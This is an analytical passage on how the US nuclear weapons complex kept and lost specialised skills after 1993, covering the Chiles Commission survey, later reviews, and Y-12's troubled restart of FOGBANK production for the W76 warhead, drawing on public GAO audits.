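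The commissioners toured the weapons complex from June 1998. They held about 75 focus groups with over 1,000 staff, and at least 100 people met a commissioner in private. They sent about 10,700 questionnaires and received 5,733 replies. To see how other employers coped, they visited or heard from organisations such as Lockheed Martin, a nuclear power company and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. They also questioned students, professors and careers officers at a dozen universities and colleges.

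The Commission considered the replies representative of the whole workforce. The overall response rate of 53 per cent was good for a voluntary questionnaire, but rates varied widely between sites. Only 21 per cent of staff replied at Y-12, which had undergone some of the deepest cuts. The table gives the Commission's figures for each site, including the number of skill areas in which managers worried that too few skilled people were left.

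| Site | Change in total staff, 1993–1998 | Questionnaires returned | Skill areas managers called fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada Test Site | −59% | 49% | 10 |
| Y-12 | −36% | 21% | 5 |
| Savannah River | −35% | 35% | 0 (tritium work only) |
| Kansas City | −29% | 58% | 10 |
| Lawrence Livermore | −16% | 51% | 5 |
| Sandia | −12% | 50% | 3 |
| Los Alamos | −7% | 72% | 6 |
| Pantex | −6% | 73% | 4 |

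### An old workforce with few recruits

Staff numbers across the eight sites had fallen by about 23 per cent since 1993. Managers had cut staff as most companies would, by hiring very few people and paying older workers to retire early. Between 1993 and 1996 Los Alamos hired about 115 scientists and engineers into its weapons divisions while more than 400 left. The imbalance was greatest at Y-12, where the weapons programme hired 60 people and lost more than 1,200.

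About 17,000 people still worked on weapons in 1998, and over 34 per cent of them were past 50, compared with slightly over 20 per cent of scientists and engineers nationally. Managers at Y-12 said three-quarters of their staff could already retire. More than half of the plant's machinists were over 50, and none was under 35.

The Commission worried that there were so few younger people to replace the older staff. It found no immediate crisis in the overall age profile, and it accepted that an older workforce is normal in weapons work, which takes years to learn and which few people leave once they have learned it.

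The figures for Los Alamos are also less alarming than they look. Its weapons workforce grew by 13.5 per cent between 1993 and 1998, partly because the laboratory took on production work. The newcomers presumably moved from other parts of the laboratory or joined when hiring picked up in 1998. They still had to learn the job, but the laboratory had people to train.

The Commission's most quoted figure, that more than 60 per cent of the nuclear designers at Los Alamos and Livermore were between 50 and 65, is hard to reconcile with its own appendix. The appendix lists 56 weapons designers at Livermore, of whom 22, or 39 per cent, were over 50. If Los Alamos had the same number of designers, more than four in five of them would have had to be over 50 for the combined share to exceed 60 per cent. The two counts may have used different definitions of a designer. The appendix does support the underlying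 worry about an ageing workforce, since only three of the Livermore designers were under 35.

The Commission asked each site how many of its staff had specialised knowledge that they could have acquired only through long experience in the weapons programme. The total came to about 9,000, but there was no common way to count such people, so the figure depends heavily on who was counting. The laboratory directors counted all of their nearly 7,000 scientists, engineers and technicians on weapons work, while the plants and the test site went through their jobs and picked out roughly one worker in five.

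The list of 43 fragile skill areas is more informative because it names particular jobs. Los Alamos was short of people to operate the presses that shape high explosives. Kansas City listed metal plating and making a spongy silicone. The test site listed designing its high-speed cameras and reading the data film from old tests. Y-12 listed broader occupations, including metallurgists, ceramics specialists and organic chemists.

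Managers can only list the skills they know they depend on. Collins's unrecognized knowledge could not have appeared on such a list.

In the questionnaire, 35 per cent of those who answered the question said that nobody else in their organisation could do their work if they took a long sabbatical. This figure probably overstates the share of jobs that depended on one person, because the question excluded respondents' bosses and anyone doing a similar job, the colleagues most likely to step in. People also tend to overestimate how hard they would be to replace.

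### How a hiring freeze loses a skill

The Commission's explanation of how skills disappear holds up better than some of its numbers. Like the designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi had interviewed, the Commission estimated that a newcomer needed at least five years of work beside experienced colleagues. If a laboratory hires nobody for five years and its senior designers plan to retire in eight, anyone it hires after the freeze will have at most three years with them, which is too short. The freeze saves money immediately, but the damage appears only after the senior designers have left.

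Hiring more people later does not fully repair a loss of know-how, because the number of teachers limits how many can learn at once. The Commission calculated that the weapons complex needed about 1,200 recruits a year to stay at its current size, 350 of them at the laboratories. It assumed that everyone over 50 would retire at an even rate within twelve years, and that other departures would continue as before. Staff at every site already complained of doing the work of missing colleagues, and the Commission feared that there would be too few experienced people, with too little time, to train the recruits.

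Security rules shortened the apprenticeship further. Recruits waiting for clearance often spent long periods on unclassified tasks unrelated to the job they were hired to do.

The country was producing plenty of suitable graduates. American universities awarded more than 140,000 degrees a year in relevant subjects to citizens and permanent residents, and the weapons complex needed only about 500 new specialists. But it had to compete with a booming technology industry. It had also not recruited seriously for years, and many students had never heard of its laboratories or plants. Careers staff advised recruiters to overcome the impression that "bombs are passé".

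Better recruiting could not give production workers regular practice in the techniques they needed. The parts of a warhead wear out at different rates, so a plant may need a repair technique once and then not again for many years. During the Cold War the plants were always building something, so workers practised most techniques regularly. Under stockpile stewardship, a technician could learn a process, use it on one batch and retire before anyone needed it again.

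Engineers could still test the non-nuclear parts of a warhead, although they no longer designed complete new weapons. Designers could no longer demonstrate their competence in nuclear tests, so the Commission concluded that review by other designers would have to be the only way to judge it. But the reviewers with the best credentials had test experience, and the number of such people could only fall.

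The complex also made little use of people who had left. Some sites called on retirees, but the Commission found no plan anywhere for recalling trained people who had moved to other jobs, even in another department at the same site. Nobody kept them up to date, whereas the armed forces pay reservists to train regularly and to come back when needed.

The lack of a settled schedule for life extension work made all of this worse, because plant managers could not say how many people they would need, or with what skills. Staff at Kansas City rated the stability of a weapons career at 2.5 out of 10, and those at Y-12 gave it 2.9. Only 44 per cent of workers under 30 expected to stay in weapons work until they retired, compared with 84 per cent of those over 50. Part of that gap is natural, because younger workers have far longer to change their minds, but the complex still needed to keep people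 it had spent five years training.

The argument is persuasive and fits what Collins, and MacKenzie and Spinardi, had found about how people learn such work, but it was mostly a forecast. None of the Commission's twelve findings describes a site failing at a job because its workers had forgotten how to do it. The Commission had no measurements of how quickly particular skills fade.

### What the Commission recommended

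The Commission made twelve recommendations in its March 1999 report. Several called for a clearer national commitment to the weapons programme, simpler lines of authority in the Department of Energy, and closer oversight by Congress. The others were about preserving the workforce's skills.

The Commission wanted the department and its contractors to hire replacements before people left, under a long-term plan for the whole complex. At the time, each site was handling the problem alone and planning only for the short term. The Commission also wanted faster security clearances and more freedom for contractors over pay and benefits, which the department controlled through an appendix to each contract.

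Apprenticeship would remain the main form of training. New designers could learn by examining ageing warheads, reconsidering odd results from old nuclear tests, planning non-nuclear experiments, and working on exploratory designs that nobody had ordered. Los Alamos and Sandia had just started formal courses, and the Commission wanted evidence that these worked before other sites copied them. Technicians were each to learn several jobs so that a rarely used technique would not depend on a single specialist.

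Designers' work would be reviewed by senior people from both design laboratories who had test experience and had taken no part in that work. The department was also to check periodically whether it still had the skills to conduct a nuclear test. The experiments still run at the test site gave staff no practice in some of these skills, such as placing instruments in a deep borehole.

The Commission's most original proposal was a Nuclear Weapons Workers Reserve, made up of former weapons staff. It would cover skills that take years to learn, not jobs a newcomer could learn in months. Members would keep their security clearances and return for a week or two each year, and the government would pay them both for this work and for being available in an emergency. The Commission insisted that they do real work beside current employees, using the skills they were meant to retain.

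This was a sensible answer to the problem of tacit knowledge, because people keep a skill by using it. A fortnight a year might keep a designer familiar with the latest computer codes and arguments, but a machinist or process chemist could need much more practice. A reserve would also not help with a process that the plant was not running, because the reservists could not practise it.

The Commission wanted recent retirees to help train recruits and to record what they knew about the warheads they had built. It also reported current staff's complaint that retirees too often did the job themselves and left nobody else a chance to learn it. Bringing an expert back can therefore get an urgent task done without passing on any skill.

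Even so, the commissioners wrote that the weapons programme was "not in crisis". They found a talented and dedicated workforce, steadier funding, and sites that had resumed hiring and training. But they warned that the complex would face "a crisis of talent" within 15 years unless it hired faster.

Chiles was gloomier when he testified seven months later. In his *Statement Before the U.S. Senate Armed Services Committee* (Chiles, 1999), he said that the Department of Energy had made too little effort to replenish its workforce and preserve critical skills. He used the Commission's work to argue against ratifying the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which the Senate rejected that month. This political use does not make the findings wrong, but the argument against the treaty was Chiles's own. Congress had asked the Commission how to preserve expertise without testing, and its report set out a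 plan for doing so.

### The Foster panel's louder alarm, 1999–2001

Congress had meanwhile appointed another group to consider whether the country could stay confident in its warheads under a permanent test ban. John Foster, a former director of Livermore, chaired it, and its members included Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, and James Schlesinger, a former Secretary of Defense and the first Secretary of Energy. The group endorsed the Chiles Commission's findings and staffing recommendations in its first report, *FY 1999 Report* (Agnew, Foster and colleagues, 1999).

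They also explained why knowledge was not being recorded. Archiving, they wrote, "perennially seems to fall victim to other tasks", because the consequences of putting it off appear years later. A recent review of the W76 showed how much expert time a thorough job could take. Specialists from the different laboratories had independently re-examined the warhead's design and test data with modern methods. They learned a great deal, but the review took about three and a half years. At that rate, reviewing the whole stockpile once would have taken more than 30 years.

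The review relied on the same small group of people the complex needed for its other work. Agnew and colleagues listed the demands on designers: checking warheads, archiving old data, working on sturdier designs and training their successors. Outside inquiries took up more of their time, and the panel wanted to end any that could not be justified.

Their second report, the *FY 2000 Report to Congress* (Agnew, Foster and colleagues, 2001), was much more alarmed in tone. It described "an impending personnel crisis" at the laboratories, less than two years after the Chiles Commission had found no crisis. Managers reported that mid-career staff were resigning, which had not worried them before. At one nuclear laboratory, the share of candidates who turned down job offers had risen from 10 per cent in the mid-1990s to 40 per cent in the first half of 2000.

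Some of this had little to do with the ageing workforce. Los Alamos had been through a fire and a scandal over missing classified computer drives, and the criminal investigations and new security rules that followed had badly damaged morale. The panel heard that some technical staff spent 30 per cent of their time on administration, up from perhaps 10 per cent. The first half of 2000 was also the height of the technology boom, when almost any employer of computer scientists would have had more job offers refused. The figures show a bad year at the laboratories, but they are weak evidence of a lasting decline.

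The panel's evidence about production was more specific and more worrying. Plant managers called their situation "an impending disaster" and said they could not hire and train a new generation of workers with the programme they had. Some facilities at Y-12 had not reopened since 1994, and the Department of Energy expected to need at least eight more years to restore full capability. Agnew and colleagues cited a September 2000 audit in which the department's inspector general found that Y-12 had not yet re-established the processes and capacity it needed for the W76 life extension. A few months later the Nuclear Weapons Council, through which the Defense and Energy departments coordinate such work, approved plans to begin the life extension.

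This was a much better warning than any figure for the workforce's average age, because it named a warhead, a plant and an approaching job, and anyone could check whether the plant was ready. It also shows why lost skill is hard to separate from decayed equipment, since workers cannot practise a process in a building that has been shut for six years.

The panel did see progress. The laboratories had reduced a backlog of warhead inspections, and Los Alamos had made its sixth trial pit. The Department of Energy had held a meeting on how to save its archives, but the archiving was still too slow to finish while experienced designers and testers were available. Congress had also created NNSA, partly to fix the confused management that both groups had criticised.

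### What had changed by 2008

The next outside review was far less worrying. In February 2005 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, judged that NNSA's contractors had generally effective strategies for recruiting and keeping people with critical skills. The laboratories and plants had evidently become better at filling jobs since the worst of 2000, and the end of the technology boom probably helped. But a site can fill every post and still have no one who has carried out a particular process, so better recruitment addressed only part of the Chiles Commission's concern.

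A task force of the Defense Science Board (2008), which advises the Secretary of Defense, reexamined the whole subject. It repeated many of the Chiles Commission's survey questions and graded the response to each of the Commission's recommendations.

| What the Chiles Commission asked for in 1999 | The Defense Science Board's grade in 2008 |
|---|---|
| A stronger national commitment and sense of mission | Weak |
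| A complete long-term plan for life extension | Slow implementation |
| A stronger relationship between the Energy and Defense departments | Improved |
| Closer coordination between laboratories | Improved |
| Better and more efficient production plants | Progress |
| Clear lines of authority in the Department of Energy | Mixed results |
| Plans to replenish essential technical staff | Progress |
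| More freedom for contractors over pay and personnel | No change |
| Wider training and career planning | Progress |
| More use of former weapons staff | Improved |
| A permanent advisory committee for the weapons programme | Not done |
| Closer oversight by Congress | Not improved |

The sites had mostly gone ahead with the measures they could largely take themselves, such as hiring, training and bringing back retirees, but most of those that needed a decision in Washington had stalled. But each grade is only a word or two, and some cover several proposals. For example, the "Improved" grade for the use of former staff reflects more work for retirees and does not show that anyone set up the paid reserve.

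The task force found that existing expertise was generally of high quality and that staff were more positive than in 1998, especially at the production plants, where the Commission had found the greatest insecurity. The share of workers eligible to retire had risen, but more slowly than projected. The Commission's assumption that everyone over 50 would be gone within twelve years was starting to look too pessimistic.

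Age was still a problem. At the NNSA sites, between 70 and 80 per cent of staff were over 40, and the Defense Science Board called recent hiring "a trickle" compared with the number of people who could retire within five years. Los Alamos and Livermore were facing layoffs, and their staff were more pessimistic about the future than in the earlier survey. The complex was about to cut jobs to save money, as it had in the 1990s.

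The board worried most about the shortage of real work. In 15 years the complex had completed only one major life extension program, for a missile warhead, and had just begun another, for the Trident submarine missile. The task force called a full range of real work "the only validated mechanism" for keeping unusual skills. It recommended that NNSA explore new warhead designs and build prototypes, even if the country never produced them.

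The premise fits what the Chiles Commission had heard about apprenticeship. The recommendation calls for more caution, because it matched the interests of people who gave evidence. Missile contractors had told the board emphatically that only funded programmes would preserve their expertise, and the weapons laboratories wanted to build a new warhead that Congress was refusing to support. Designing a new weapon would give designers practice, but it would be less useful to a plant worker who had to reproduce an old material exactly, because the new design might not use that material.

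Nearly all these reviewers judged skill indirectly, from ages, job offers, morale and the opinions of managers. The task force admitted that it could not assess whether the United States could still take a new weapon from design to production, because the country had not tried for over 15 years. Y-12 was already undertaking a smaller test of the same ability by restarting production of parts for an old warhead.

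## Relearning to make FOGBANK, 2000–2008

In 2000, NNSA decided to resume production of FOGBANK at Y-12 for the W76 life extension. It planned to finish the first refurbished warhead in September 2007 but missed that date by a year, mainly because a new plant produced material that was unusable in the warheads.

Most of the public record comes from GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an unclassified summary of a secret audit. The auditors toured Y-12, Pantex and Kansas City and interviewed officials at all three design laboratories. They then worked with NNSA and the Department of Defense to prepare the public version, which covers dates, money and management in detail but contains almost nothing about chemistry.

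### What officials have said about the material

The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* collects remarks that Thomas D'Agostino, then the head of NNSA, made to Congress in 2007. He told the House that FOGBANK was "a very complicated material", that Y-12 had a purpose-built facility for it, and that it mattered to the W76 life extension. Later that year he told senators that it was an "interstage material" whose chemical details were classified. Outside experts have mostly taken "interstage" to mean that it sits between the primary and the secondary. D'Agostino also said that workers purified it with an extremely flammable cleaning agent.

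Other officials said less. Dennis Ruddy, who ran Y-12 for its contractor, described the work of a purification plant there but said he could not discuss the material, its composition, its use in the weapon or the process. By August 2009 NNSA had become just as guarded. In questions and answers reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency confirmed only that some American nuclear weapons contain FOGBANK and that it was using the material in the W76, and would not say what FOGBANK is or does.

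A year earlier, the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis (2008) had pointed out in *W76 LEP Back on Track* that officials used the code name freely when they thought it might help them get money for the proposed replacement warhead, and then stopped. Their openness in 2007 may therefore have had a political purpose, but nothing they said then conflicts with GAO's later findings.

### When production stopped

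Accounts of when Y-12 stopped making FOGBANK differ by a few years. According to The War Zone, the plant closed its FOGBANK building after it completed the last of the original W76 warheads in 1989. NNSA says the decision to end production and dismantle the building came in the early 1990s, after W88 production ended. GAO writes that Y-12 made the material in the 1980s and that the production facilities stopped operating in the 1990s.

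All three accounts could be right. Workers may have made the last batch around 1989, managers may have decided a few years later that no more was needed, and crews may have demolished the plant after that. The difference has little effect on the length of the gap. About a decade passed before NNSA decided to resume production, and Y-12 did not have a full-size FOGBANK plant running again until about 2006, some 13 to 17 years after the old one stopped.

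The decision to close the plant was more sensible at the time than it looks now. During the Cold War the United States replaced old warheads with new designs, so a material from an old design had no obvious future use. The Department of Energy did not start its life extension programme until January 1996. In its own defence, NNSA notes that the decision came before anybody had planned to refurbish the W76.

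### What Y-12 lacked in 2000

When the W76 programme began, NNSA ranked FOGBANK among its highest risks. The material was hard to make even for people who knew how, and almost all of those people had retired or left by then. Y-12 had suffered some of the worst staff losses in the weapons complex during the 1990s.

The plant had also kept few records of the process. The staff who restarted production used the surviving records to reconstruct it. The reconstructed process ran, but the material it produced was wrong. GAO does not explain why the plant had so few records. Secrecy may have discouraged people from writing things down, or the makers may have seen no need to describe a job they did every week.

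The old production building was gone too. Only a small pilot plant remained, with a few machines that Y-12 had used to make test quantities.

A new team can usually make up for one of these losses. If the records are poor, it can ask the people who did the work, and if those people have gone, it can study their equipment and try to work out what they did. But Y-12 had few records, very few experienced people and only a handful of small machines.

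In 2000, NNSA's managers were planning on having to relearn how to make FOGBANK. The agency has since denied that it forgot the process, although it accepts that the departure of experienced staff made the job harder.

### The warning from the W87

NNSA had recently had trouble with the first warhead life extension, on the W87, which the Air Force carried on its Peacekeeper missile. By the end of 2000 that work was about two years late and more than $300 million, or about 70 per cent, over its estimate, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2000).

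A design change meant to strengthen the warhead's structure did not work as planned, and every major production plant ran into difficulty. Some were restarting work that the Department of Energy had moved between sites as it shrank the complex, and plants had problems with safety and technician training. But GAO put most of the blame on weak management in the Office of Defense Programs, the part of NNSA responsible for the stockpile. The share of that office's units with a vacant or temporary manager had risen from 17 per cent in 1996 to almost 65 per cent in 2000.

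In its own review of the W87 work, which GAO quoted in 2009, NNSA advised managers to demonstrate each production process "early and often". It also warned that managers with limited resources are often wrong to think "we did it before so we can do it again".

That is good advice for anyone restarting an old process, because a past success is evidence only about the people, equipment and supplies that produced it. An organisation that has replaced all three retains little more than the knowledge that the task is possible. That knowledge is useful, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged when discussing how a country might reinvent the bomb, but it isn't enough to base a schedule on.

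GAO had also recommended in 2000 that NNSA appoint a manager for each life extension before it began work on the W76. NNSA did appoint a programme manager for the W76, but the manager had no control over the building on which the whole schedule depended.

### A plan in three parts

NNSA's plan for FOGBANK was a reasonable one:

1. Build a new production plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process before full production.
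2. Use the surviving pilot plant to practise on a small scale while the new one was going up.
3. Develop an alternative material that would be easier to make, in case FOGBANK could not be made to work.

These three measures would have given staff time to make mistakes, an inexpensive place to make them, and a fallback if they failed, but NNSA carried out none of them as planned.

| Step | Plan | What happened |
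|---|---|---|
| Work in the pilot plant | Throughout construction of the new plant | 2000 to 2003, then again from 2004, with less done than planned |
| New plant starts operating | March 2005 | About a year later |
| Time to relearn the process | Two years | About one year before the final batches failed |
| Alternative material | Develop it alongside FOGBANK | Dropped early, then revived in 2007 |
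| First refurbished W76 | September 2007 | September 2008 |
| Navy starts to install refurbished warheads | April 2008 | Put back to April 2009 |

#### The new plant

NNSA thought two years would be enough to test and perfect the process. Drawing on lessons from the W87, it chose an early opening date, March 2005, and worked backwards from it to schedule design, construction and testing. Two years of trials would have ended in March 2007, six months before the first warhead was due. But NNSA left no room in the construction schedule for delays or extra costs, so any delay would shorten the time for relearning.

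Y-12 had not built a new manufacturing facility for 30 years, so its managers were out of practice at running a construction project and applying safety rules to it, a problem that was not specific to FOGBANK. The contractor underestimated how long it would take to train and certify staff on the equipment, calibrate the instruments, and otherwise prepare for operation.

NNSA and the contractor also disagreed about which safety guidelines applied and how to interpret them. Late in the project, NNSA told the contractor to follow the more conservative requirements for nuclear facilities. The contractor then needed more time to install, among other things, equipment that could withstand earthquakes and bad weather.

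The dispute needed a quick decision, but the W76 programme manager had no authority to make one. Y-12 was managing the construction and reported to a separate NNSA site office. When the March 2005 date passed, the programme manager took the problem to the Deputy Administrator for Defense Programs at headquarters, where it remained unresolved. The plant opened about a year late, which cut the time for relearning from two years to one.

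According to The War Zone, the new plant was very likely the building that Y-12 calls its Purification Facility. Solvent-level alarms forced workers to evacuate that building three times in March 2006, about when the FOGBANK plant must have been starting up. If the identification is correct, the argument over safety rules concerned a real hazard. The identification is uncertain because Ruddy described the Purification Facility as a place for reprocessing material from old weapons, which differs somewhat from making new material.

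#### The pilot plant

Staff worked in the pilot plant from 2000 to 2003. Then the money ran out, because NNSA had moved funds from the W76 to programmes it then considered more urgent, including the life extensions of the W87 and the B61 bomb. NNSA paid for more work in 2004, when it could see that the new plant would be late.

In the renewed trials, staff discovered that certain techniques strongly affected the quality of the finished material, and they changed the process to meet the requirements. GAO does not identify the techniques, but they were probably details that experienced workers had once taken for granted. The staff still did less than NNSA had planned, and GAO concluded that they missed chances to learn more before the large plant opened.

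This part of the plan looks the easiest of the three to have done properly. The building already existed and was equipped, and the trials did not depend on settling the dispute over the new plant. Stopping them caused no immediate harm to the W76, because its first warhead was still four years away, and that probably made the money easy to take. NNSA more or less conceded the point in its reply to GAO's draft. William Ostendorff, its principal deputy administrator, wrote that for one weapon, which he did not name, funding priorities "had an adverse effect on the complete execution of the risk mitigation plan".

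#### The alternative material

NNSA considered a cheaper and simpler substitute for FOGBANK in 2000 but dropped the idea for three reasons. Its managers were confident that they could make FOGBANK because the complex had made it before. Los Alamos could not yet show by computer simulation that a substitute would behave exactly like FOGBANK. And the Navy strongly preferred FOGBANK, which had a record in nuclear tests.

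The first reason is almost word for word the assumption that the W87 review warned against, though the review may have come later. The other two reasons were much better. The United States no longer tested warheads, so nobody could detonate one containing a substitute to see whether it worked. Warheads containing FOGBANK had exploded as intended in Nevada, which gave the Navy good grounds for preferring it to a material supported only by calculation.

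But NNSA began serious work on a substitute only after it needed one, when it could have developed one earlier without committing to use it. GAO argued that by continuing its research, NNSA would have learned by 2007 whether the substitute was good enough to use, and might also have reassured the Navy.

### The bad batches and "Code Blue"

In March 2007 NNSA discovered that the final batches of FOGBANK had problems. GAO reports that NNSA could not produce usable material, but does not say what was wrong with the batches. The first refurbished warhead was due six months later.

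NNSA responded with an emergency effort called "Code Blue", which made FOGBANK a priority for the design laboratories and the production plants, so Y-12 no longer had to solve the problem alone. NNSA later said that commercial companies had helped too. The effort was not enough to meet the September date, and NNSA delayed the first warhead by a year.

The agency also revived the alternative material, for $23 million. Computer models had improved since 2001, so Los Alamos could now analyse substitutes with more confidence. Its officials told GAO that NNSA expected to certify the new material for the W76 by the end of 2009 and could switch to it if FOGBANK gave more trouble. By August 2009 NNSA no longer thought it would need the substitute. It was finishing the certification because it had already spent the money and wanted protection against future problems, but it and the Navy preferred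 to use the same material throughout the W76 stockpile.

Pantex had prepared to start assembling refurbished warheads in September 2007, but it had nothing to assemble and spent fiscal 2008 on standby. Part of the standby money went to keeping its technicians' skills fresh, a sensible precaution after Y-12 had lost the know-how to make FOGBANK.

### An impurity the process needed

In 2009, Los Alamos explained the failure in "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", an article in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal*. The War Zone quotes parts of the article and summarises the rest.

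The new team had reconstructed the process from historical records and installed it in a building that met modern health and safety standards. The material they made was purer than the original, but it did not work as intended because it lacked an impurity that FOGBANK made the old way had always contained.

The old purification process had left some of the impurity behind, and this slightly altered the structure of the material. A later stage of production depended on the altered structure. Nobody at the original plant had documented this dependence, tested for it or controlled it. The modern purification process removed more of the impurity, so the later stage no longer gave the right result.

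The new team had one useful clue in the old records: the original makers had seen failures similar to some of its own. The old plant had evidently not been perfectly reliable either. This may have been because the amount of impurity varied from batch to batch, although the published accounts do not include this explanation.

After investigators traced the cause, the team worked out how much of the impurity FOGBANK needed. The team now adds that amount in a separate step and monitors it. *Curating the Stockpile*, a short comment from the disarmament campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, identifies the impurity as the key to the problem.

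The makers of FOGBANK purified a material to a certain level without realising that they should not purify it further. This is a clear case of what Collins called unrecognized knowledge, like the capacitor lead of the TEA laser.

Interviews with retiring staff would therefore not have revealed the impurity's role, but an operator might have described the old purification step in enough detail for the new team to copy it exactly. An exact copy would have kept the impurity, even if nobody understood why the method worked.

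The engineers could not have copied the old process exactly, however, because the new plant had to meet modern safety rules and presumably had new equipment and suppliers. They also had no way of knowing that this particular change would matter. Cleaner material is usually better, so a competent chemist who noticed the difference might well have welcomed it.

None of the public accounts specifies which purification process the pilot plant used, so it is also hard to say whether more work there would have exposed the problem. Further trials with the modern process might have revealed the bad material years earlier, but trials with the old one would have kept producing good FOGBANK and given the staff false confidence.

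The explanation comes from Los Alamos, which designed the warhead and helped restore FOGBANK production, and outsiders cannot check the chemistry. GAO's report, published the same year, does not mention an impurity. Still, the explanation gives a specific mechanism and remedy, and it fits GAO's finding that small differences in technique affected the product's quality.

NNSA said four times in its 2009 questions and answers that the new FOGBANK was "as good as, if not better than" the original. This was a slightly odd assurance. The Navy wanted the material because it matched what was in the warheads the country had tested, and the trouble had started when Y-12 made a version that was better by the ordinary standard of purity. NNSA's other statement, that the new material met its design requirements, was better supported. The new process may well be better in one respect, since the staff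 now control something their predecessors got right by accident.

### The first refurbished warhead

NNSA says it has made FOGBANK successfully since spring 2008. That August, officials visiting Y-12 confirmed that the plant had finished its first set of refurbished W76 parts. They would not name the material that had delayed the work, but they openly described the problem in remarks that Lewis reproduced. Ted Sherry, the federal manager at Y-12, said, "It's quite challenging to reconstitute something you haven't done in awhile." Ostendorff said nobody should underestimate how hard it is to resume a production process many years after stopping it.

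NNSA completed the first refurbished W76 warhead in September 2008. Under NNSA's procedure, the plants make a limited number of warheads before full production and take some of them apart to check that the production process is sound. The W76 was still at that stage in mid-December.

The new plant had started operating in about March 2006, so it took roughly two years to produce good FOGBANK, the time NNSA had allowed in its original plan. But NNSA had expected Y-12 to manage without an emergency effort across the whole weapons complex, and without that help Y-12 might have needed longer. Even so, NNSA estimated the time needed for relearning much more accurately than the time needed for construction. GAO observed that the one-year delay in opening the plant corresponded almost exactly to the one-year delay in the programme.

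The Navy had planned to start putting refurbished warheads on submarines in April 2008. When they did not arrive, it had to replace ageing parts in the old ones. NNSA intended to catch up and still finish on time by making more warheads each year than it had planned. Its production officials told GAO that they might not manage the faster rate if they got no extra resources or if anything else went wrong, and that both were realistic possibilities.

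In August 2009, deliveries to the Navy were still late, although NNSA said FOGBANK was no longer the reason. The agency delivered the last of the refurbished warheads in 2018. By then, NNSA had revised the programme's schedule and budget several times and reduced the number of warheads, according to GAO's follow-up on its recommendations.

### What the trouble cost

GAO put the cost overrun from the FOGBANK problems at $69 million.

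| Purpose | Cost |
|---|---|
| Solving the production problems | $22 million |
| Developing the alternative material | $23 million |
| Keeping Pantex ready to assemble warheads | $24 million |
| Total | $69 million |

Less than a third of this money went to fixing FOGBANK production. The rest paid for a substitute that NNSA decided it did not need and covered costs at an assembly plant that had to wait. When one site cannot make a part, the sites that depend on it still have to pay their staff and keep them in practice.

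Some accounts give a total of $92 million, apparently by mistake. That figure is the sum of $69 million and $23 million, but the $69 million already includes the $23 million for the alternative material.

In fiscal 2009, NNSA's baseline, its official cost estimate for the whole W76 programme, was $3.137 billion. The overrun was about 2.2 per cent of that and less than a quarter of the W87 overrun, which is much less well known.

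The percentage is only a rough guide, because NNSA kept changing what the baseline covered. The programme's estimated cost was $2.1 billion in fiscal 2004, $6.2 billion in 2005 and $2.7 billion in 2006. Over the years, the share of the stockpile due for refurbishment ranged from 25 to 86 per cent. The accounting rules also changed. In 2005 the W76 estimate had to include a share of general overheads, including the wages of forklift drivers who unloaded trucks for every weapon type. A year later, NNSA again reported many of those costs separately. Depending on the baseline, $69 million is roughly 1 to 3 per cent of the programme's cost.

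More seriously, the $69 million does not include the new plant. GAO does not say how much the plant cost to build, and notes that the 2004 estimate for the W76 excluded construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Thought for the day, courtesy of Fogbank* (2009) mentions a Washington Post article that put the cost of the facility at $23 million. GAO gives the same figure for the alternative material, so the newspaper may have confused the two.

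The total also leaves out the planned work in the pilot plant and the time NNSA had set aside for relearning the process, both of which Y-12 would have needed even if everything had gone to schedule. GAO measured how far NNSA overshot a plan that already allowed for lost knowledge, so the full cost of letting the capability go must have been higher, probably by a good deal once the building is counted. That cost has to be weighed against whatever the government saved by not running a FOGBANK plant for a decade or more with no warheads to put the material in. GAO did not estimate that saving, and without it nobody can say whether closing the old plant saved money overall.

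## Was the knowledge lost or the project mismanaged? The dispute since 2009

GAO gave two reasons for the trouble with FOGBANK. First, the people who could make the material had left, leaving few records. Second, NNSA knew this from the start but failed to carry out its own plan for dealing with it. The auditors concluded that the delay and extra cost "might have been avoided" if NNSA had carried out the plan well. In 2009 Congress was arguing about new warheads, new factories and a new arms treaty with Russia, and many of those who cited the audit stressed the reason that suited their position.

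### Four readings

GAO's auditors concluded both that knowledge had been lost and that the project had been mismanaged, but their six recommendations to NNSA addressed only management. They covered realistic schedules, money to deal with known risks, coordination between the managers who build a plant and those who need it, and consistent accounts. GAO did not recommend that the agency keep better records or retain experienced staff. NNSA generally agreed with the recommendations. In its public letter of December 2008, it did not deny that it had lost knowledge, although it sent classified comments separately.

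Eight months later, NNSA did reject GAO's claim that knowledge had been lost. In its August 2009 questions and answers, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reprinted, the agency quoted GAO's sentence and replied that NNSA "did not lose the recipe". The agency said it had dismantled one plant, had to build another, and met the difficulties to be expected when starting to make a complex material. It admitted only that the departure of experienced staff had complicated the work.

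Others took the case as proof that American expertise was decaying. In May 2009, Ralph Vartabedian wrote in the Los Angeles Times article *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters* that the delay appeared to confirm old fears about experts retiring and taking their knowledge with them. Philip Coyle, a former deputy director of Livermore, told him, "I don't know how this happened that we forgot how to make fogbank", though he did not think the deterrent had suffered. That August, Walter Pincus of the Washington Post wrote that the affair showed every weakness critics had complained about for years, including an untrained workforce and outdated buildings.

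Supporters of new warheads had been making a related argument since at least 2007. According to The War Zone, the NNSA promised in a briefing that year that the proposed replacement warhead would get rid of an "expensive 'specialty' material" between the two stages, along with the unique facilities it needed. Congress stopped paying for that warhead in 2008, and President Obama cancelled it in 2009. After that, the debate was about the factories. In July 2009 six senators from both parties told Obama that his new treaty with Russia should come with a ten-year estimate of spending on the stockpile and the weapons complex.

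Pincus linked the senators' letter to FOGBANK. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *More Fog on FOGBANK* (2009) replied that the letter had grown out of "a much larger basket of issues". But the Center suspected that Jon Kyl, one of the six senators, had thought about how to use FOGBANK to promote new weapons and facilities. Most public descriptions of how advocates used the case come, like this one, from their opponents, so it is hard to say how much FOGBANK influenced Congress.

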